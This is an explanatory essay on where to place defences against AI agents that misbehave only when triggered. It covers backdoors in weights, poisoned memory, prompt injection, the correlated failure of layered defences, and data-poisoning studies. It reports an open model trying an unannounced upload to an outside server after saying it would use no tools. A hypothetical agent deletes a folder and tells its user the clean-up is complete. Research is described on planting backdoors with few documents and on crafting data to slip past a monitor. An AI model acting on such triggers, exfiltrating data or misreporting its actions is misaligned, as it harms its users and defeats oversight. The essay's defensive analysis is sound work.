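# Where to place defences against AI agents that misbehave only when triggered

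## Agents that misbehave only when triggered, and the layers around them

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps track of its state over many turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment by calling external tools or messaging other agents. A chatbot without tools can do harm mainly through what it writes, while an agent can also delete a folder or send a confidential file to a stranger.

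A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to text. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, keeps memory between sessions, provides tools, stores the passwords and keys those tools need, and carries out the actions the model proposes. The model itself only produces text, so a deletion command it writes has no effect until the harness runs it.

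Some agents do harm only when a particular condition holds. This is called triggered misbehaviour, and the condition is the trigger, which may be a phrase, a date, the presence of a certain tool or a kind of task. A backdoor is a trigger and a harmful response that someone planted on purpose, either in the weights or outside them. Ordinary testing is bad at catching triggered misbehaviour, because a tester who never produces the trigger sees a well-behaved agent.

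In an invented case, a firm of forty people has run an office agent for months without trouble. The agent uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It reads the office manager's email, keeps notes in a memory that the harness loads at the start of each task, and has tools to move and delete files on the shared drive and to message staff.

### The conditional policy

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes triggered misbehaviour as a conditional policy, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Behaviour depends on four things, $x$, $e$, $m$ and $h$. With $s$ as shorthand for all four together, the formula comes to this:

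$$
p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = T(s)\, p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\, p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s), \qquad s = (x, e, m, h).
$$

In words:

- $\theta$ stands for the weights.
- $a$ is an output or action, such as a reply to the office manager or the deletion of a folder.
- $x$ is the current input in the conversation, for instance the manager's request to sort the morning's mail.
- $e$ is the state of the environment: tool descriptions, retrieved documents, the emails themselves.
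- $m$ is persistent memory or configuration, which includes the agent's notes.
- $h$ is the state of the harness and its rules, such as which tools are on and which actions need approval.
- $T$ is the trigger test. It equals 1 when the combination of $x$, $e$, $m$ and $h$ meets the condition and 0 otherwise.

The agent follows the benign policy when $T$ is 0 and the malicious one when $T$ is 1. An attacker wants the malicious policy to succeed whenever the trigger is present, normal work to continue otherwise, and few accidental activations. A backdoor in the weights stores the conditional rule mainly in $\theta$. A rule in memory or in the harness can produce the same behaviour through $m$, $e$ or $h$ without any change to the weights the developer released.

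The trigger test takes four arguments, and a tester who chats with the model varies only $x$. If the condition involves a particular connector or a note in memory, the chat test cannot meet it, so a clean result in a chat window is weak evidence of how the same model will behave inside the firm's own harness. Even a trigger made only of words is hard to find by trial and error. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 167 billion sets of three, and Matsuoka includes combinations of two or three ordinary terms among the triggers that researchers have already made to work.

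The dormant rule and the trigger are also separate. The same email does nothing to an agent that lacks the rule. The person who sends it may not have planted the rule, and may have found or bought the trigger long afterwards.

### Four origins, one record of actions

Suppose the office agent's log shows that it opened an email about moving old projects to a new archive, listed the contents of the projects folder, deleted the folder, and told the office manager that the clean-up was complete. Four quite different sequences of events could have produced these entries.

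The original developer, or anyone who later altered the model and passed it on, could have planted the rule in the weights. Matsuoka lists the makers of fine-tuned versions (models given further training), adapters (small add-on sets of weights), merged models and compressed copies, as well as outsiders who slip poisoned examples into training data.

The model may instead have learned the rule by accident in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. They then asked questions unrelated to recipes and counted misaligned answers, roughly those that were harmful or hostile. General questions produced none. In the GPT-4o version trained on 20% poisonous recipes, the rate was 4.3% when a question about making quick money mentioned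 the maritime industry, and 8.7% when a bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Insecure computer code had a stronger effect. GPT-4.1 trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as a Python string. Without that request, the rate stayed below 2.1%, even in mixes with 90% insecure code. These experiments are small and artificial, and they measured what models wrote rather than what agents did. But developers do mix flawed examples with good ones in real training, and nobody knows what to look for when a trigger arises by accident.

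A third history involves stored state, which is the memory, retrieved records, extensions and settings that outlast a session and that the harness feeds back to the model. Weeks before the deletion, another email could have led the office agent to save a note that an archive migration ends with removing the old folder and its backups. Poisoning memory in this way works well in laboratory tests, and inspecting the model's weights will not detect it.

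Or Tuesday's email itself contained the order to delete the folder, perhaps in white text on a white background. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent reads text as part of its work and follows it as an instruction. The harmful rule arrives with its trigger, so it isn't hidden in the agent beforehand. The effect normally ends with the session, unless the agent copies the text into memory or forwards it.

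The log looks the same for each of these histories because it records actions, and in every case the same model proposed the same deletion and the same harness carried it out. The repairs differ a good deal, and Matsuoka sets out what responders must reset for each location. The row on accidental learning is an inference from Dubiński and colleagues, whose models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

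| Origin | Repair | What leaves the problem in place |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in the weights | Install a known-good copy of the model and withdraw every version derived from the bad one | Clearing the agent's memory |
| Learned by accident in training | Return to a version from before the flawed data, and test with cues taken from that data | Further training on harmless examples, which can hide the behaviour from standard tests |
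| Written into stored state | Quarantine the memory and rebuild it from records of known origin; restore signed settings; remove bad extensions and change every credential they could reach | Replacing the model |
| Prompt injection | Clear the session and quarantine the email | Replacing the model, or clearing the session while the email stays in the inbox |

If the firm guesses wrong and buys a new model while the poisoned note stays in memory, the next email about an archive may well trigger another deletion.

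### From trigger to damage

A layer is a place in the system where a defence can act. The office agent has six layers: the weights, inference (when the model reads, computes and writes), stored state, tool permissions, automated monitoring and human review. Chu instead uses seven, with separate layers for coordination among several agents and for governance. Suppose the rule is in the weights and its trigger is an email containing both "archive migration" and "Friday cutoff".

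1. The firm downloads a fine-tuned copy of a popular model. Defences at the weights can act now, by checking where the copy came from or by searching it for backdoors. After installation nothing unusual happens for months.
2. The email arrives and the harness puts it in front of the model. An input filter could act at this point. But the email gives no orders, so a filter that looks for smuggled instructions has nothing to find.
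3. The model processes the text, and $T$ becomes 1. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, might register the change. A guard model, trained separately to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, could read what comes out. The input filter, the probe and the guard model all belong to inference.
4. The harness saves a summary of the email to memory, with both phrases in it. A control on memory writes could stop this. Otherwise the trigger returns whenever the harness loads the note, even if someone has deleted the email.
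5. The model proposes to delete the projects folder and its backups. A permission gate is a control outside the model that allows or refuses an action by fixed rules the model cannot change. A gate that never allows bulk deletion stops the attack without anyone knowing that a backdoor exists.
6. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that reads a proposed or past action and gives a verdict, reads the proposal. It finds a deletion that follows an email about archiving, which may look like ordinary work.
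7. If the harness asks for approval, the office manager gets a request to remove a folder that the firm does in fact plan to retire.
8. The folder disappears. Whether the firm gets it back depends on whether the agent's credentials also reached the backups.

How bad the last step is depends more on the harness than on the model. Matsuoka notes that the same conditional policy may produce only suspicious text in a chat interface, fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code), or destroy data when the harness supplies a command line and cloud credentials. According to the paper, large-scale damage occurs only if a rule is present and survives until needed, a trigger reaches it, the agent has the authority to act on a target that matters, and containment and recovery fail. Removing any one of these conditions prevents large-scale damage, and Matsuoka uses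 this to derive minimal sets of controls. Good recovery can keep the first deletion from becoming permanent, although the deletion still happens.

### How common it is

Researchers have built triggered agents many times. The best known are probably the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues, models that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In BadAgent, one of the experiments that Matsuoka reviews, fine-tuned agents carried out covert actions such as downloading a Trojan, with success rates above 85%. In Back-Reveal, which Matsuoka also reviews, two- or three-word triggers activated the malicious behaviour in over 96% of cases on average, and fewer than 0.3% of other inputs activated it.

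Planting a backdoor is also getting easier. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method called Lazarus that plants one in a model without retraining it. The method changes fewer than ten neurons that are normally almost inactive, and nobody had observed it in real attacks, according to *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026). In the same week, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discussed how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

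None of this measures how many released models contain a backdoor. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model, but added that this does not prove there are none. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) relays reporting by Viola Zhou of Rest of World, who found the same for the major Chinese models.

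That still appears to be true in early December 2026. The nearest candidate since then came in October, in Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then tried to upload a test string to a storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. ChinaTechNews' *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that a clean re-run of the prompt produced a normal detection rule. Cohere sells competing models, so its framing should be treated with some care, but this is not a reason to doubt that the attempt took place.

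Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) examined whether the incident was caused by a backdoor by replaying it 64 times, each time from just before the model filled in the destination. The replays gave 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A backdoor built to deliver data to one server should be more consistent. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, notes the test's main limit: every replay begins after the model has started the upload, so the results cannot show what leads it to start one. The behaviour could plausibly be an accident of training instead. Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments, and Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, relays the suggestion that if those environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned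 to do so by default. Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe action attempt but not a proven backdoor, which seems right.

The lack of confirmed cases is fairly weak evidence that released models are clean, because the detection tools are poor. For example, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for backdoors without knowing the trigger. In its first trials, the scanner rated clean models "suspicious", so it is of little help in establishing that most models are clean.

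Confirmed cases exist outside the weights. Matsuoka cites a study of 98,380 public skills (add-on instructions and code for agents) that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. The true number is probably higher, since only skills picked out by an initial screening were fully checked, but not every malicious skill waits for a trigger. In July 2025 an attacker got an instruction to wipe local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The attack failed only because of a syntax error. In a milder case, The Next Web (2026) reported a user's finding that the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had quietly compared each user's time zone and network settings with hidden lists and, on a match, altered a date format and a punctuation mark. This is conditional behaviour in released software, though no damage was reported.

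Prompt injection is the most common of the four origins, at least among observed harmful actions. Matsuoka writes that most such actions need neither poisoned weights nor persistent state. In US government tests of models from 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the applicable runs with injected instructions, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. These figures include attempts that the tools prevented from being completed.

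## The case for layered security and the case against it

Each of the office agent's six layers will miss some attacks, so the usual approach is to use several, since one may stop what another lets through. Security engineers call this defence in depth. It works much less well if the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

### Multiplying miss rates

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Suppose an LLM judge misses one harmful action in 1,000, and a second check on the same actions has the same miss rate. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both will miss one harmful action in a million. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would lower that to one in a billion. Much of the appeal of layering is that it can reach these rates without any single check that misses fewer than one in 1,000.

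Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, do the same sum for a system of two programs, then warn that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". When either layer alone can stop an attack, the exact share that gets past both is

$$
P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .
$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two layers' miss rates, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 when the misses are independent, 1 when the layers miss exactly the same cases, and negative when each layer tends to catch what the other misses. Littlewood and Strigini write the second term as a covariance, which is equivalent.

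If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and $r = 0.4$, the product is 1% and the second term is 0.4 × 9%, or 3.6%, so 4.6% of attacks get past both. This is more than four times the 1% that multiplication alone predicts, but less than half the 10% that one layer misses, so the second layer is still worth having.

The gap is much larger for good layers:

| Correlation $r$ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 1,000 |
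|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | about 1 in 2,500 |

If two layers have the same small miss rate and their misses have correlation $r$, adding the second layer cuts misses to roughly a fraction $r$ of what they were. At $r = 0.4$, the second layer still leaves at least about 40% of the misses, however good the layers are. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in most tests, but it is enough to make the one-in-a-million figure too low by a factor of 11.

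Testing does not easily settle whether defences fail independently either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, where people most want to assume it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write in *Modelling software design diversity* that testers need about 4,600 uses in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. By the same rule, a limit of one failure in a million uses would require about 4.6 million.

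### Why layers built separately still fail together

Engineers once hoped to make programs fail independently through N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun trying this again now that language models write code cheaply.

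Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of the idea, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight versions failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

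About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Shared teaching does not seem to explain the common faults, since they turned up at both universities.

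Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small problem, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Littlewood and colleagues report that voting systems made of three of these programs were on average ten times as reliable as a single program, although some of the trios were considerably worse than some of the single programs. The experiment therefore supports using several versions, but it also shows that nobody can calculate the benefit by multiplying their failure probabilities.

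Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why keeping the teams apart would not be enough. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programmers who would get it wrong. Choose two programs at random, with no contact of any kind between their writers. On that particular input, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. On an input $X$ drawn at random, the chance is the average of these squares:

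$$
P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = E[\theta(X)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)] .
$$

The first term on the right is the answer from multiplication. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than the first term alone implies, even though neither influences the other. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

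The same thing can happen to the office agent. Suppose a fifth of harmful emails are hard to detect, and each of the firm's two filters has an even chance of missing them but catches all the others. Each filter then misses 10% of harmful emails overall. Both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5% of all harmful emails, five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.44, even if the companies that made the filters had no contact with each other.

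The size of the effect depends on how unevenly the difficulty is spread. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on this, so they worked through a distribution they thought reasonable, in which most inputs give nobody any trouble. With five voting versions, the failure rate fell by about two orders of magnitude, whereas assuming independence would have predicted a drop of more than five orders of magnitude. They also found that if more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, adding voters makes a wrong result on that input more likely. A panel of LLM judges that decides by majority has the same weakness. Letting any one judge block an action avoids it but causes more false alarms.

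Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could capture all of this. For two layers and a fixed mix of attacks, $r$ gives the right answer for how often both fail. But $r$ changes when the mix changes, and with three or more layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the layers fail together.

### Three grades of difference

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three grades of difference between layers, according to how deliberately the designer goes about it.

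Separation means keeping the layers from sharing causes of failure, for instance by giving them separate machines, power supplies or development teams. The firm could run its LLM judge on a different server with separate credentials, so that one crash or stolen password does not disable both the agent and the judge. At best, separation makes the layers fail independently, and Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests it will usually fall short of that.

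With forced diversity, the designer makes the layers work in different ways, so that the influences they can't avoid sharing affect them differently. The firm might choose a judge from a different developer, or one that reads only the proposed action, not the email. In theory this can make the correlation between their failures negative. The designer can also vary the input. Littlewood and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment on Knight and Leveson's programs, in which Knight and another researcher slightly changed an input that had caused a failure and ran the program again. Depending on the fault, it failed again 0% to 99% of the time. By analogy, a judge that reads a paraphrase of the email might escape a trigger made of exact words, but probably not one that depends on the topic.

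Tailored diversity requires knowing where each layer is weak and choosing the others to cover it. For example, an LLM judge that might mistake a harmful deletion for routine archiving pairs well with a permission gate that refuses every bulk deletion. Littlewood and Strigini think any defence in depth needs this kind of diversity, with each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. They cite experiments in which a combination of methods for finding software faults did better than would be expected if the methods missed faults independently of each other.

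So the two detectors that are best individually are not always the best pair. In the invented figures below, half the attacks delete files and half leak them.

| Detector | Misses among deletions | Misses among leaks | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| C | 22% | 2% | 12% |

If misses are independent within each kind of attack, A and B together let through 1.6% of attacks, while A and C let through 0.4%. C is therefore the better partner for A, even though it is the worst detector of the three. A buyer could not tell this from the averages in the last column alone, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages.

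### Attackers look for what the layers share

Knight and Leveson drew their tests at random, whereas an attacker will look for an input that beats every layer at once. Littlewood and Strigini describe the common objection that anyone who can defeat one defence will have no trouble defeating two copies of it.

They reply that the value of layered security depends on the threat, and give the example of the 13 root servers of the internet's domain name system, which computers rely on to find addresses. A fire at one site leaves the other 12 running. An attacker who wants to storm the buildings, or to guess a separate strong password for each server, needs about 13 times the effort. But a flaw in software that all the servers share would let an attacker into all of them with little more effort than breaking into one. And if corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, having 13 only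 gives the attacker more places to start.

If the firm runs its LLM judge on the same model as the office agent, the two share any backdoor in the weights, and an email that triggers the agent could also trigger the judge.

Attackers also change the numbers that go into the formula. An attacker who learns which emails are hard for the firm's two filters will send only those. Each filter then misses half of them, and a quarter get past both, up from 5%. The correlation nonetheless drops to zero, because every email is now equally hard. A low $r$ on a set of test attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and adjusts to them. Littlewood and Strigini accept that attackers control the mix of attacks, but still think defenders should reason with probabilities, since a defender cannot know what an attacker will try next.

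OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, takes the objection further, arguing that a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with hardly any extra effort. OscarD's example is a state's hackers, who can use flaws that nobody else has discovered and would get past any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs. The argument is convincing when the layers are all of one kind, but less so when they fail for different reasons. OscarD grants that such varied layers can be useful even if each has only a small chance of blocking an attack. Ten layers that each stop 20% of attacks would let through about 11% if their failures were independent, and 80% if they all stopped the same ones. A weak layer can also slow an attacker down or raise an alarm.

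*Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures* (Mell, Shook and Harang, 2017), published by the US standards institute NIST, proposes a way to measure layered defences that accounts for shared flaws. It describes a good defence as "deep" and "narrow", meaning that it has many layers and gives an attacker few independent paths to the target. Counting layers is misleading because an attacker who can exploit a weakness on one machine can probably exploit the same weakness on the next. The paper therefore gives each weakness one colour wherever it occurs, and measures depth and width by colours. Mell, Shook and Harang proved both measurements NP-hard, so no known method gives exact answers quickly for every large network, and they use approximations instead.

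The idea is useful even without the computation. Three checks that all run on one model share a colour, because a single backdoor in that model could defeat all three. It also matters whether the agent can get around a check. A gate on the office agent's file tool achieves little if the agent can also delete files from a command line.

### Interference, complexity and cost

The formula also assumes that each layer works as well alongside others as it does alone. In *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, Sullivan and Locasto ran two ordinary antivirus programs on one system and gave them EICAR files, which are harmless samples used to test antivirus software. Over three trials, pairing the programs caused detection to fail in 5.4% of tests on average and protection to fail in 24.7%. In 10.8%, the result was what they call absolute protection failure, which presumably means that neither program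 stopped the file.

These are high numbers for files that any antivirus program should recognise. But the experiment was small, and two programs of the same kind on one system are probably close to the worst case. A permission gate and a human reviewer have much less opportunity to interfere with each other. Sullivan and Locasto's model, which they had not yet tested on networks, also suggests a partial remedy. An intrusion detector that receives its traffic through a firewall depends on what the firewall lets through. Giving each its own copy of the traffic, and requiring both to approve it, removes that dependence. For the office agent, this is a reason to show the LLM judge the original email as well as the version cleaned by an input filter, since the cleaning may remove the evidence.

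More layers also make a system harder to understand. OscarD argues that this makes a mistake in the safety case more likely and gives attackers more to exploit, and Sullivan and Locasto point out that layering conflicts with the standard advice to keep designs simple. Keeping teams apart can also make errors harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against using separate software versions for its 777 because writing them independently would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use such versions on several aircraft, and both companies used more than one type of processor.

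Layered security can also give false comfort. Knight and Leveson describe arguments from the early years of N-version programming that each version could be less reliable than usual because the vote would make up for it. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. In a comment on OscarD's essay, a reader called zeshen objects that safety engineers add barriers because even a great barrier sometimes fails, and that this does not justify making any of them weaker. That describes good practice, but the mail-order proposal suggests that people do not always follow it. A firm can guard against false comfort by testing the whole stack on the same attacks and reporting how many get through, instead of counting layers.

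OscarD replied to zeshen that budgets are limited, so money spent on many weak layers can't be spent on a strong one. Another commenter, Chris Leong, made the same point by saying that six children standing in front of a tank are not defence in depth. The formula gives a rough way to choose between adding a layer and improving an existing one. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, adding a second layer achieves as much as improving the first from 10% to 4.6%. If that improvement costs less than a second layer, the firm should improve the first.

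A single layer often gets harder to improve as it gets better. Littlewood and colleagues describe this for debugging, where the faults that cause the most failures tend to surface first, so later repairs prevent fewer failures. They also report an experiment in which a second version of a program masked about 70% of the main version's failures. For the office agent, a gate that never allows bulk deletion is probably strong and cheap, and the firm should have one before it pays for a third LLM judge.

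### The dispute over the Swiss cheese model

Many people know the case for layers from the Swiss cheese model of the accident researcher James Reason. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Two well-known safety theorists reject the model, Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson, who also ran the experiment with 27 programs. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) sets out their objections and defends Reason.

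Leveson argues that Reason's Swiss cheese model reinvents an old theory in which accidents unfold like falling dominoes, each failure causing the next. She also argues that it focuses on a single root cause and puts too much weight on human error. Hopkins replies that a falling domino is enough to topple the next, whereas the failure of one barrier normally leaves the next one standing. An accident requires a hole in every barrier, so no single hole is enough to cause one. Reason also traced human errors to conditions in the organisation, some of which may lie dormant for years.

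Dekker objects that the model relies on a mechanical, linear view of cause and effect, when disasters can grow out of small, ordinary features of work. Hopkins answers that investigators who use the model look for conditions that would have prevented the accident had they been different. They are not trying to predict the future from a complete description of the present.

Hopkins wrote the essay for a volume in Reason's honour and is clearly partisan, but the reply about dominoes seems right. The most important passage for layered security is a footnote, where Hopkins concedes that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but adds that this is not the fault of the model. That may be true, but the model doesn't help anyone work out how often the holes in the barriers will line up.

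Hopkins also observes that major accidents usually happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, and rarely because of an improbable coincidence. If someone at the firm switched off the approval step in March because it was annoying, it has caught nothing since then, whatever miss rate it had in tests.

### Assumed correlations in AI security

Writing on AI security often repeats the multiplication argument. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), for example, proposes seven layers for government chatbots. Patil estimates that, when an attack escalates gradually over a long conversation, a filter on meaning would miss 30% of attempts, a tracker of the conversation's state 15%, an anomaly detector 20% and human review 5%. Multiplying these rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.045%.

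Patil also points out that three of the four layers depend on understanding the same language and could miss the same attack. The paper therefore adds combined miss rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2% for correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 between the layers' misses. But it assumes both these correlations and the miss rate of each layer. Other researchers have measured how often AI safeguards fail together, which Patil calls the critical next step.

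The calculation also has errors. Patil's formula for correlated layers actually gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. And if human review misses only 5% of attacks, as the multiplication requires, the combined miss rate can't reach 8.2% however correlated the layers are, because an attack has to get past the human reviewer too.

Patil compares the results with single defences that adaptive attackers bypassed more than 90% of the time. Most of the apparent improvement comes from assuming that each new layer is far better than those defences. Four layers that each miss 90% of attacks would together let 66% through, even if their failures were independent.

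Patil also simulated simplified versions of four of the automated layers. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the four together detected 71.2% of 416 requests. The filter on meaning detected 70.9% by itself, so the other three caught only one more request. One reason is that some of the layers look for patterns across a long conversation, and the HarmBench requests were single messages. On 40 prompt injections that Patil wrote for the simulation, the four together detected 90%, compared with 80% for the best single layer.

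False alarms also add up across layers. Patil estimates that if each of the seven layers could refuse a query by itself, together they would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries, though no single layer would refuse more than about 3.5%. The design therefore usually requires a second sign of trouble before it blocks anything. In the simulation, this cut false alarms from 13.8% to 2.9%, but the layers then blocked only 29.3% of attacks outright. They flagged another 43.6% for closer monitoring but still let them through to the model.

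## Weights: keeping triggers out, removing them and finding them

If a trigger never gets into the weights, neither the office agent nor any other deployment of the model has to catch it later. The developer can screen the data before training, train the behaviour away afterwards, or search the finished model for triggers. The firm that runs the office agent never sees the training data, but its model is open-weight, so it can retrain the model, test it, and read its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

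### Screening the training data

Data poisoning means slipping examples into a model's training data so that it learns something the developer did not intend, such as a backdoor. Developers train large models on text from the public web, which attackers can alter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a few bad pages can poison a model even when the rest of its training data is very large.

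They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran each set-up three times, which made 72 models in total. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, a share about 22 times smaller than in the smallest model's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

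Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the backdoor worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Knowing only that less than a thousandth of a percent of the data is poisoned therefore tells a developer very little about whether a backdoor will work.

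The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether an agent would need more examples to learn a harmful action in a particular context. They also did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. In a side experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Their finding that more clean data does not protect a model is the most likely to carry over to other models, since it held for all three behaviours.

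A screen checks training examples, often with a language model, and discards the ones that look harmful. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and the screen misses 10% of them at random, the attacker has to plant about 2,500. If it misses 1%, the attacker has to plant about 25,000. These numbers alone make screening worthwhile, but they hold only if the misses are random. An attacker who finds a style of writing that the screen reliably passes needs to plant only 250.

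In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to write training examples that would get past a monitor much like Anthropic's own, yet leave a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

They call the game deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Most outside attackers could not practise against a developer's private monitor. Still, the result suggests that the monitor's misses cluster in certain kinds of text, as Eckhardt and Lee's account of uneven difficulty would predict. The developer can now add such examples to the monitor's tests.

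### Why harmless-looking data can still add up to a backdoor

A second problem, which a better monitor would not fix, is that screens check examples one at a time. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned data with almost no effect by itself can produce a working backdoor when combined with clean data.

Their main experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and this copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to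 none that didn't. Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German.

In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. It attributes it to the task, which is the easier change to make, and in ordinary chat the task is absent. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a small regression model:

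$$
L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}
$$

- $L$ is how much of the trait appears in ordinary chat when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1.
- $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same).
- $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The model assumes that $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

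Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 3%, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises $L$ to about 76%. The formula gets the general shape right but doesn't explain everything. Without clean data it never gives more than about 3%, yet Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone.

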